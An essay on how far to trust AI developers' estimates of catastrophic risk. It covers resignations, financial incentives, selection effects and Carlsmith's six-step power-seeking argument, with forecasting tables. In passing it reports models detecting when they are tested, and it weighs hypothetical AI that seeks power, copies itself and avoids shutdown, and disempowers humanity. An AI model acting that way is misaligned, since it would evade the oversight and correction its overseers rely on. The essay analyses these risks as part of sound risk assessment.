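In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two colleagues who stayed publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

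If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, the reason may be that they have seen more. But they may also have joined earlier, when a small company with worried founders had less to offer people who simply wanted a well-paid job. Or they may feel safer admitting their worries to Marks. Only the first explanation would be a reason to give their views special weight. Comparing people who joined in the same year but rose to different levels would help to separate the effect of what people learned on the job from the effect of who joined early. Marks was giving an impression of colleagues, though, rather than reporting a poll.

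Marks's remark counts against the cynical theory that people with the most money at stake will be the calmest. Senior staff usually hold more shares than junior staff.

### Who leaves

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson says OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but he thinks this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers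 and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

Robinson was well placed to judge how carefully OpenAI works. He also wrote that, when it comes to that kind of care, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", so by his account some of the most relevant expertise belongs to people who have never trained a model.

Many others had left before him, and Gizmodo remarks on how often OpenAI loses the people who lead its safety work. But a departure doesn't always mean that someone fears catastrophe. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, and that two cofounders of xAI left the same week with friendly farewells. Some worried people move to another lab. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic in 2024. A move like that can lower the average level of worry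 among staff at one lab and raise it at another without changing the industry's average.

People who stay may still be worried. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues felt "almost resignation". They had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs that those who truly put safety first should leave (*Bengio*, 2026). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information that the public lacks, but he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough.

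If the more worried staff leave, later surveys will be harder to interpret. Imagine a lab with 1,000 staff, of whom 300 put the risk at 20% and 700 put it at 2%. Their average is 7.4%. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among the remaining 850 falls to 5.2%, and the share who give at least a 10% risk falls from 30% to 18%. Newspapers could report that lab staff are becoming less worried even though nobody has changed their mind.

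Resignations could also lower the average at the places people move to. Suppose the 150 who resign join safety nonprofits whose 150 existing staff average 30%. The nonprofits' average falls to 25%, so both groups now look calmer than before. A survey that sorts people by current employer can't detect this. The organizers would have to ask where respondents used to work, or follow the same people from job to job.

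### What people can comfortably believe

Bengio says he once had the opposite bias. For years he played down colleagues' arguments that their work was unsafe, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe", and it came from love of the work rather than money.

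Builders can also have a financial stake in AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each, and the Associated Press reported that the price rose 17% that day. A hypothetical employee with 10,000 shares would have held $830,000 in stock at the offer price and gained about $141,000 that day. Someone in that position has a strong reason to hope that AI development continues and that Anthropic does well.

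But this doesn't have to lead anyone to call AI safe. An employee needs some belief that makes it acceptable to stay, which could be that the risk is tiny, or that the risk is large and careful people should therefore build it first. Bengio says that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. Shares and professional pride could therefore encourage employees to give quite high estimates of risk, as long as they also conclude that their own lab should keep going. Listeners should probably be most suspicious of that conclusion, whatever the estimate of risk.

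### What people can safely say

Builders also don't say everything they believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company then dropped those terms. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left later that year, partly so he could publish more freely.

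In a more recent, disputed case, OpenAI said on October 1, 2026 that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whose account is right. Either way, colleagues who were thinking of speaking up may have become more careful.

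Pressure of this kind makes public silence from a lab's staff a poor guide to what they think, but it has much less effect on how informative a warning is. In the calculation at the start, 20% of builders warn if no catastrophe is coming and 40% warn if one is. Suppose only one worried builder in 20 dares to speak. The chance of hearing a warning from any given builder then falls to 1% if no catastrophe is coming and 2% if one is. A warning is still twice as likely if the danger is real, so it should change a listener's estimate as much as before. But silence is now almost equally likely in both cases (99% and 98%), so it would lower a 10% estimate only to about 9.9%, whereas open reassurance lowered it to 7.7%.

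### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them, because people seldom invent such things. The same reasoning applies to builders who warn about AI. Suppose a researcher who sincerely fears AI has a 20% chance of resigning with a public warning if doing so costs nothing, and a 5% chance if it costs a fortune. For someone who doesn't believe the warning and mostly wants attention, the chances are 4% and 0.1%. The sincere researcher is five times as likely as the insincere one to give a warning that costs nothing, and 50 times as likely to give one that costs a fortune. Having to give up money makes warnings rarer, but it makes each one much better evidence that the speaker means it.

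Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his, and so had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Still, he holds shares in OpenAI, and the post with his warning drew more than 115 million views, attention that some people would value more than money. On balance, it is hard to read his resignation as a sales pitch. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which someone trying to hurt his former employer would probably have left out.

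Sincere people can still be wrong, however. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who criticized the September warnings, remembers an engineer who had left OpenAI and was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer may have been just as sincere as Coxon. Giving up shares shows that a person believes something, but a listener still has to ask what the belief is based on. Coxon has seen models detect when someone is testing them, which he calls "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", but that is far from enough to settle whether AI will kill everyone.

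### Warnings that help a company

Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI use warnings about AI's dangers to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals. The warnings could raise valuations because a system able to overpower humanity could also do a great deal of paid work, and investors may focus on the paid work. The second charge is easier to illustrate. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't sign a letter in favor of models with downloadable weights. In the company's own statement, its chief executive Dario Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with superior AI, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Amodei may well believe these warnings, but the crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether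 or not the dangers are real, so the company had a commercial reason to issue them either way.

Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledges existential risks. This is weak evidence, for a similar reason. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over ones they leave out, so a cautious lawyer would include the risk even if nobody at the company thought it likely.

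The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, falls somewhere in between. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, but signing was not a great risk for junior employees whose bosses publicly agreed with the letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI itself supports the idea.

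The letter's request was also mild. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a call for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably sign, so the signatures don't show how likely signers think a catastrophe is. They also don't show what share of lab staff agree, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, had no opinion or never seen the letter.

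Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why even sincere leaders keep racing. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, so each prefers to slow down only if the others do. A lab can therefore call for a collective slowdown without giving anything up until the others agree, so the actions it takes by itself are better evidence of what its leaders believe. OpenAI paused its training after the July break-in, and in the fall it shelved a model that had failed its safety tests. Both decisions delayed it in a race it wants to win. But they were responses to a security breach and bad test results, so they show that its leaders took those problems seriously, not how likely they think extinction is.

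### People who study the risk

Risk researchers are also a selected group, and the selection mostly raises their estimates of risk. Hardly anyone spends a career on a danger they think is imaginary. A machine learning engineer who finds the case for AI catastrophe silly will go back to work rather than spend years writing a careful rebuttal.

Suppose 1,000 people read the case, and half of those it convinces take up the subject, along with 1% of the rest.

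| The case convinces | Convinced researchers | Unconvinced researchers | Share of the field that is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of the 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 600 of the 1,000 | 300 | 4 | 99% |

The field looks united either way. An outsider would learn far more from the share of ordinary readers who find the case convincing, which is six times as high in the second row, than from the field's agreement. Field's experiment took a small step toward measuring that share by having builders read short texts about advanced AI, which barely changed their minds.

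Filters also shape which arguments a newcomer hears. Forecasters who are uneasy about very high risk estimates compare the situation to Christian theology, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on refuting it. Someone who debates the defenders will usually lose, because the defenders already have an answer to the objection. In AI, each skeptic tends to raise a different objection, and risk researchers answer them one at a time. Nobody has the job of collecting the best objections and improving them. Some of the older arguments also came from people who imagined AI quite unlike today's neural networks, and it isn't obvious which ones still apply.

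This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one side wins every debate, but it can't show that the side is wrong. Biologists who answer creationists have also spent much more time on the subject than most of the people they argue with, and the biologists are right. The effect also has exceptions, since some people who study AI risk for a living give fairly low estimates of it and keep working on it.

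Social pressure is harder to separate from evidence. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many labs and safety organizations are, often become more worried about AI. They may have met better-informed people, but people who leave their old friends for a close-knit group also tend to adopt its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Lab staff live in the same area and go to some of the same parties, so an engineer's fear of AI may come partly from the safety community rather than from anything the engineer saw in a model. If so, agreement between the engineer and a safety researcher is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views independently.

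Money and pride also affect risk researchers. A nonprofit that works on AI catastrophe needs donors who think one is possible. Bengio's letter is partly a recruitment pitch for his nonprofit, LawZero, to which he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He has no shares to protect, but he has devoted his life to reducing the risk and would find it painful to learn that the risk was small. By the same test that favors Coxon, a risk researcher's most informative statement would be that the danger is smaller than they thought.

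### Before and after

The direct way to separate selection from learning is to compare what the same people believed before and after they became builders. The large surveys of researchers instead record the current views of people already in the field, so their results mix the effects of who entered the field with the effects of what they learned there.

Bengio and Krueger each describe such a change, and both became more worried. Two essays can't show what usually happens, partly because someone who grew calmer has less reason to write about it. Bengio changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he realized that the field was further along than he had assumed. His expertise may have helped him see what ChatGPT meant, but anyone could try it. Krueger learned that his colleagues had weaker reasons for their calm than he had supposed, and that AI researchers often didn't know the arguments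 they were dismissing. That is inside knowledge, but it is about the people who build AI rather than the technology.

In a better study, researchers would ask students for their estimates before they choose a career, and again every year or two. Any difference between future builders and their classmates at the start would be due to selection. If the difference appeared only after the builders began work, they would more likely have learned something or adopted their colleagues' views. The researchers would have to promise anonymity, since staff who fear for their jobs won't answer honestly, and keep in touch with people who quit.

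## Which parts of the AI risk question does engineering knowledge answer?

Without such a study, a listener can't tell how much of a builder's estimate of the risk comes from what the builder has learned. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" breaks down into a chain of smaller questions, and builders know a great deal about some of them but have no special knowledge of others.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

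While working at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith wrote out one such chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. These systems would outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

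He divided the route into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps happen. The table adds what builders know about each step.

| Step | Estimate | What builders know | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: people can afford to build such systems | 65% | How well current systems work, which methods are still improving, what training costs | Investment, chip supply, regulation |
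| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | Whether planning makes a system more useful, or emerges in training anyway | What customers want, rivalry between companies and countries |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | How well training controls behavior, what tests miss | What executives find attractive, the threat of lawsuits |
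| Serious failure: deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How systems fail in use, how fast engineers can fix them | The least careful developer, how governments react to earlier accidents |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | How hard it is to shut down a system that has copied itself | Military and political strategy |
| Catastrophe: this ruins humanity's long-term future | 95% | Nothing special | Ethics |

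Multiplying the estimates gives the chance that all six steps happen:

*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051*

That is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six original numbers. He never put much faith in the exact figure. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and trying low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. The chain is more useful for showing what kind of knowledge each step requires than for estimating the risk.

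Builders know most about capability, although scaling laws predict abilities poorly and lab staff see only a few months further ahead than everyone else. They also know a lot about the incentives to build systems that plan. Carlsmith's main doubt about those incentives was that collections of specialized tools might do the same jobs. That doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2021, because labs run agents on long projects.

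Engineering knowledge answers only part of the question of how hard alignment is. Because builders don't directly control what a model ends up aiming for, Carlsmith expected fully safe systems to be very hard to build, but he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. His 40% estimate also depends on what people would choose to deploy. A company might release a system it has doubts about because the system is very profitable or a rival is about to release one. An engineer can estimate how often tests would miss a dangerous system, but a lawyer may know better than the engineer what the company would do with a worrying result.

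*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument as claims that can be checked more directly against evidence. One claim is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Builders can test this, and the experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use already provide some evidence for it.

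The risk of a serious failure depends on the least careful developer as well as the typical one. Suppose ten companies can build these systems and each has an independent 95% chance of avoiding a disaster. The probability that all ten avoid one is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). An engineer may know how careful one company is, but has to guess about the other nine. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination, though he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning.

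A disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of disempowering humanity. Whether it led to disempowerment would depend mostly on how governments, armies and companies reacted. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is mainly an ethical question. If AI systems took over and then created a good future, some people wouldn't call the result a catastrophe, and knowing how to train a network doesn't help anyone decide whether they are right.

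### Changing only the engineering numbers

Suppose a builder thinks Carlsmith was too doubtful about capability and too gloomy about alignment. A listener who trusts the builder on both raises capability from 65% to 95% and halves alignment difficulty from 40% to 20%:

*0.95 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038*

The total falls from 5.1% to 3.8%. Both changes are large, but they pull in opposite directions, so a builder who is impressed by AI and confident of controlling it ends up fairly near the original answer. Other changes do more:

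| What the listener changes | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1% |
| Capability to 95%, alignment difficulty to 20% | 3.8% |
| Capability and incentives to 100% | 9.9% |
| Capability and alignment difficulty to 100% | 19.8% |
| Alignment difficulty to 1% | 0.1% |

Even if a builder is certain that powerful systems are coming and that safe ones are much harder to build, that alone can't raise the total above about 20%, because the other four probabilities multiply to that. But if the probability that safe systems are much harder to build is close to zero, the total is too.

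To justify 1%, though, a builder would have to know that systems nobody has built yet will be easy to keep safe. Builders can't yet establish this even for today's models by looking inside them, and their tests are weakest on rare failures. Answering this question is how builders could lower the total most, but their evidence on it is still poor.

### Where superforecasters disagreed

In 2023, superforecasters worked through the same six steps for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith compares their final medians with his own numbers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

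| Step | Original estimate | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Serious failure | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for capability, incentives and alignment difficulty, the steps that builders know best. Multiplied together, their numbers for those steps come to 42%, twice his 21%. Using their numbers for those steps and his for the rest gives a total probability of about 10%. But the superforecasters thought it far less likely than he did that power-seeking systems would do enormous damage, that people would fail to recover, and that the result would count as a catastrophe. Replacing only his numbers for these three steps with theirs lowers the total to 0.1%. Better engineering knowledge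 would probably have settled little of this disagreement.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view. One reason was that he considered the catastrophe step largely philosophical, so he saw less reason to defer to good forecasters on it. By the same reasoning, there is less reason to defer to good engineers on that step.

### Dates depend on a chain too

Forecasts of transformative AI also depend on how much computing power companies will buy, how much algorithms will improve, how far AI will speed up research, and how quickly people will put new systems to use. Builders know most about algorithms and the automation of research. The supply of computing power depends more on investors, chip factories and electricity, and deployment depends on customers and the law.

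*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecasting model based on "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to produce an "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

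An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose such a system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and the system arrives in about 3.1 years. If a builder has underestimated the requirement by a factor of ten, the system arrives about a year later. If instead investors lose interest and computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year, the delay is about a year and a half, which is longer than the delay from the tenfold engineering error.

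An automated coder doesn't transform society until people use it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of the US economy. It described a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and told respondents that this referred to AI's capabilities, not its adoption. In that scenario, experts expected the economy to grow by around 4% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecasts. The difference is large, but the US economy grew that fast after the Second World War.

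The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. An engineer who knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 therefore couldn't settle most of that dispute. But that dispute was about growth and jobs, and knowing AI's capabilities could matter more for questions about catastrophe.

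### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) helps to show how much capability matters for catastrophe. In May and June 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

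| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is 10% in the rapid scenario, five times the 2% in the slow one, so a person's risk estimate depends substantially on how capable they expect AI to become. A listener who accepts both figures, ignores the possibilities in between, and thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at 6%. That estimate would rise to 9.2% if an engineer convinced the listener that rapid progress was 90% likely, or fall to 2.8% if the engineer convinced them that slow progress was 90% likely.

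Capability may matter more than these figures suggest. Progress could be slow until 2030 and rapid in the 2040s, and that possibility probably accounts for some of the 2%. We also can't tell from the medians what builders in particular think. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the panel's make-up for an earlier round, in which 120 of the 277 experts were computer scientists or industry staff.

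Optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage, so the panel expects warnings. Builders may be able to predict what is likely to go wrong first, but whether governments will respond well is a political question.

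The median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute said this didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The suspension shows that a government can act quickly, but a single order is weak evidence of how governments would handle a disaster.

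### Which answers would change people's minds?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for the specific questions that divide people worried about AI from skeptics. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 worried participants, including safety researchers, and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two sides spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and summarizing each other's views on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

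Hardly anyone changed sides. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

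The organizers and participants proposed about 250 questions that might explain the gap, most of which would be answered by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their view of the risk. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would worry more if it could, and the worried group would worry less if years went by and it still couldn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

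Engineers can answer this question, and the break-in at Hugging Face is relevant evidence, although breaking into a company's computers is not the same as surviving attempts to shut the system down. Progress in many other AI abilities would have changed few minds, even though people argue about it constantly. The worried participants would learn most from alignment research results, while the skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or AI systems that visibly sought power.

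An average effect of 5% can include much larger effects from some answers. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical worried person who estimates the risk at 25% and asks a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would cut the person's estimate to 6.2%, while the more likely answer would raise it only to 29.7%. By the study's measure, a question like this is among the more informative ones. A surprising engineering result can therefore change someone's mind a lot, but nobody can count on getting one.

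The two sides mostly agreed on capability. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Yet their final estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 170. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. People who build AI can help explain how it acquires goals, but they have no particular insight into whether people in remote places would survive an attack.

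Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did. The study was small, and the organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so near-term questions might explain more of the disagreement among people with less extreme views.

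### Does splitting the question distort the answer?

A long chain of steps can make an estimate too low, because people are often reluctant to give a step a very high probability even when they should. Someone who gives each of six steps 85% gets a total of 38%, while 98% for each would give 89%. The superforecasters may have made this mistake, since they gave the whole chain a 1% chance while their medians for the steps multiply to only 0.2%. Multiplying a group's medians can also mislead, so the bias may not explain the whole difference.

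Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three steps and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. The bias makes any total from a long chain doubtful, but it distorts comparisons less. Raising the capability estimate from 65% to 95% and halving the estimate for alignment difficulty multiplies the total by 0.73, whatever the other four estimates are.

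A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. For example, someone could use an obedient AI to start a pandemic, which none of the six steps covers. A builder who proved that alignment is easy would have ruled out only part of the danger.

The steps also affect one another. Multiplying their probabilities is still correct, because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but a listener who changes an engineering number has to reconsider the later numbers too. Suppose the builder who says 95% for capability thinks powerful systems are only a few years away. Society would then have less time to prepare, so the listener might raise serious failure from 65% to 80% and disempowerment from 40% to 60%. With alignment difficulty still at 20%, the total becomes 6.9%, which is above the original 5.1%. Before these two changes, the builder's views had lowered it to 3.8%.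 The listener may need to ask someone other than the builder about the later steps.

Builders could also object that they understand whole systems, and that asking them about separate steps loses this understanding. An engineer who has been through several launches may sense a danger in how problems combine, such as a deadline that shortens testing just as a new model becomes harder to test. Carlsmith suspects that superforecasters' advantage may similarly lie in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into an argument. Experienced builders may well have the same kind of skill.

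A listener can preserve a builder's tacit knowledge by asking for an overall estimate as well as estimates for the separate steps. Suppose the builder's overall estimate is 30%, but the estimates for the steps multiply to 5%. If the builder attributes the gap to rushed tests, the listener can raise the estimated chance of a serious failure, and other people can check whether deadlines shorten testing. If the builder can't explain the gap, it may still reflect tacit knowledge. But that knowledge covers the model, its training and the company that releases it. The builder's intuition about how parliaments and armies would respond is no better trained than anyone else's.
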